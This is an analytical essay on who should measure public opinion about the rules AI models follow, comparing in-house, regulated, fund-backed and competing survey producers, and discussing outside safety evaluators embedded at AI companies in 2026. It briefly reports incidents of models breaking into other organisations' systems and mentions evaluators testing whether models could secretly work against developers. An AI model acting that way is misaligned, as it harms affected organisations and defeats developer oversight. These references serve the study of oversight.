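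Inconsistent answers can change whether a rule passes. Suppose 77% of people support a rule, but everyone gives the opposite of their settled view one time in ten. The survey would show 71.6% support (0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1). In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, a statement needed roughly 72.3% agreement in both groups of participants, so this rule would have failed. A checker could estimate how often this happens by asking some people the same question twice.

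Checking procedure alone is not enough, because a company could run a flawless survey about trivial rules. Ovadya and colleagues deal with this by asking whether the result of a public process is "substantive", meaning specific enough to act on and focused on the real issue. A values regulator would likewise need to be free to comment on questions the company chose not to ask.

### Outside evaluators of AI safety in 2026

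Much of the work of measuring public values is ordinary polling, for which a survey firm is better qualified than an AI company. AI companies might still object that outsiders don't know enough about models to do the work well, since someone has to know what a model can do and which rules engineers can train into it. Ovadya and colleagues accept that the companies are closer to this knowledge. *Democratising AI alignment* suggests having panels from several disciplines vet the briefing materials that participants read, ideally free of corporate influence. A company could supply the facts while somebody else decided how to present them.

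Organizations outside AI companies have already done some of this measurement. In 2023 the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans which risks developers should test language models for. Its *Alignment Assemblies* names OpenAI as the partner, while Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley* says the non-profit ran the exercise alone.

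In the autumn of 2026, AI companies gave outside safety evaluators much closer access, after several incidents in which models had broken into other organisations' systems. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, but METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

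OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised in September.

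How evaluators should be paid is less settled. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Contact between evaluators and staff is also disputed. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

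Six companies made a shared, voluntary commitment to outside auditing when they signed the White House Accord of 29 September. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord neither names the auditors nor sets detailed standards for them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

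None of these arrangements covers the measurement of public values. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says the accord commits companies to monitoring whether their systems follow "human intentions and values", but the accord's specific concerns are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they shouldn't. Apollo will take a developer's intentions as given and test whether a model could secretly work against them. A model could pass every such test while following a rule that most people dislike. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the choice of values as a separate problem from supervising a model, and says societies should make that choice democratically.

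The new arrangements are still useful precedents for access and publication. A values survey should be easier to open to outsiders than a training run, because it contains few trade secrets apart from questions about unreleased products. The arrangements are weaker precedents for funding, and NPR reports that evaluators face an imbalance of power with the companies and possible conflicts of interest.

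### Four designs

The first design in the table is close to current practice, and parts of the last already exist. The other two use ideas from official statistics and from proposals for safety audits.

| | In-house with disclosure | In-house with an outside regulator | Independent producer, common fund | Several competing producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company picks its researchers | The company picks its researchers but has no say over the regulator's head | A board that companies don't control picks the head for a fixed term | Each producer picks its own staff |
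| Funding | The company pays | The company pays for surveys, and a levy or public money pays for the regulator | Companies pay into the fund, and the fund pays the producer | Grants, clients and donors pay |
| Data access | Outsiders see what the company releases | The regulator also sees unpublished surveys | The producer holds the answers, and companies supply models and technical facts | Access depends on what companies offer each producer |
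| Publication | The company decides | The company publishes, and the regulator comments without its consent | The producer publishes on a fixed calendar, with no early sight for companies | Each producer decides, and some clients may keep results private |
| Duty to respond | None, unless the company promises one | The company answers the regulator's criticisms in public | Each contributing company adopts a finding or explains why not | None, unless companies agree to address every survey that meets a set standard |

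Disclosure is the easiest option, and a company could start almost immediately. OpenAI already publishes survey data. Before each survey, it could also publish its questions, cut-offs and grounds for rejecting a result, which would leave it much less room to choose a convenient method afterwards. But readers would still have to trust that it had not withheld surveys with unwelcome results.

An outside regulator could inspect results that AI companies had left unpublished. It might also set standards for the whole industry, much as the non-profit AVERI hopes to do for safety audits. AVERI's founder, the former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, said it would research standards but leave the auditing to others, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The British regulator's experience with the Labour Force Survey suggests that such a regulator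 would notice problems sooner than it could get anyone to fix them.

AI safety work has a detailed model for the common fund. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would also rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference. The audit trial in Gujarat, whose reforms included central payment, gives some reason to think such a fund would help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. Rotation would suit surveys less well, because changing the survey firm can disrupt a series, but the producer could keep the questions constant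 and change the firm that does the interviews.

If contributions to the fund were voluntary, the largest contributor could threaten to withdraw after an embarrassing survey. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need a law, which would give politicians a chance to interfere. A government that controlled the official account of what people want from AI could use it to justify restricting what chatbots say about the government. Safety evaluation has already become political. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their supposed ideology, and that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

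A government body would not necessarily earn more trust than a company either. In Anthropic's survey, 20% of Americans trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, only 5 points more than trusted AI companies. In a 2026 poll by Verasight, Republicans were the group most likely to trust the government over Anthropic on AI safety, by 38% to 9%. The president was a Republican at the time, so this preference might not last after a change of president.

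The protections that statisticians have won would reduce this risk. The law could set the levy for several years at a time, limit the grounds for dismissing the producer's head and keep ministers away from questions and release dates. Recent American experience shows that such protections last longer when no single person or body can remove them. Ovadya and colleagues add that many AI companies and their users are beyond the reach of any one government. Abiri would let each country add its own rules to a common set, which would also prevent one government's survey from being taken to represent everybody.

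Competing producers offer the best protection against capture, because a company or a minister would have to influence all of them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, says in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* that it would like others to run similar exercises. But a company can then quote whichever survey suits it. If five honest firms each ask 1,000 people the same evenly balanced question, the highest result will on average be only about 1.8 percentage points above the truth. If the firms use different wordings, as in the hypothetical medical example, the company could gain 17 points by choosing among them.

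Outside producers aren't automatically careful either. Of 112 AI surveys whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues examined, 43% used online samples without any quotas or adjustment, and only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Outside researchers have studied public opinion on how AI should behave. For example, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) covers German and American opinion on AI moderation. Long-running surveys are rarer because funding is unreliable. A German tracker questioned about a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024, but in January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running American equivalent. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, so an AI company may end up producing the main American series by default.

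Under any of these designs, a company could ignore the results. Ministers can ignore the unemployment rate too, but the figure is public, so others can ask them why. Abiri's proposed duty to adopt a finding or justify departing from it would allow similar scrutiny of how companies respond to findings about public values, while still letting a company reject a popular rule that it thought dangerous. The duty would work poorly if companies could meet it by saying that they take all views seriously. A better rule would require them to name the finding, the part of their own rules that it affects and the reason for any difference between the two.

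An independent producer would probably be most useful for a short list of disputed questions about model behaviour, asked every year in more than one wording. Companies could keep doing their own research, with disclosure, and academics could repeat the producer's surveys. This arrangement, which no country or company has tried, would cost less than moving all values research out of the companies and would let them test new questions quickly.

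### When models have already influenced the answers

People who talk to a chatbot every day may come to share some of its values. Under any of the four designs, an independent survey would then accurately report values that the chatbot had influenced.

Suppose 60% of people agree with the rule a model follows on some moral question, and each year conversations with the model persuade a tenth of those who disagree. Agreement rises to 64% after one year and about 71% after three. The company hasn't changed the rule, yet honest annual surveys would show the model matching public opinion more closely each year. *AI Finds A Way* recommends asking people repeatedly because norms and laws change. That advice seems right, but repeated surveys alone can't distinguish changes in opinion that would have happened anyway from those the model caused.

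Current evidence doesn't show how large the effect is. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of people who used AI daily at work worried about becoming mentally dependent on it, compared with 62% of those who never used it at work. Using AI may have reassured the daily users, or people who worried less may have been more willing to use it. Anthropic thinks early adopters' outlook probably explains why the heaviest users worry less. The heaviest users supported government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else (74% compared with 71%), so their opinions don't differ on everything.

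A producer with enough access could measure the influence directly. It could randomly assign volunteers to one of two versions of a model with different rules on a disputed question, then compare their views after several months. The company would have to supply both versions, but it might prefer not to know the result, which is a reason to have someone else run the experiment. The experiment wouldn't settle whose answers to use. Some people will have changed their minds because they learned what the technology can do, and their new opinions may be better informed. The producer could publish the views of new and long-standing users separately, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.
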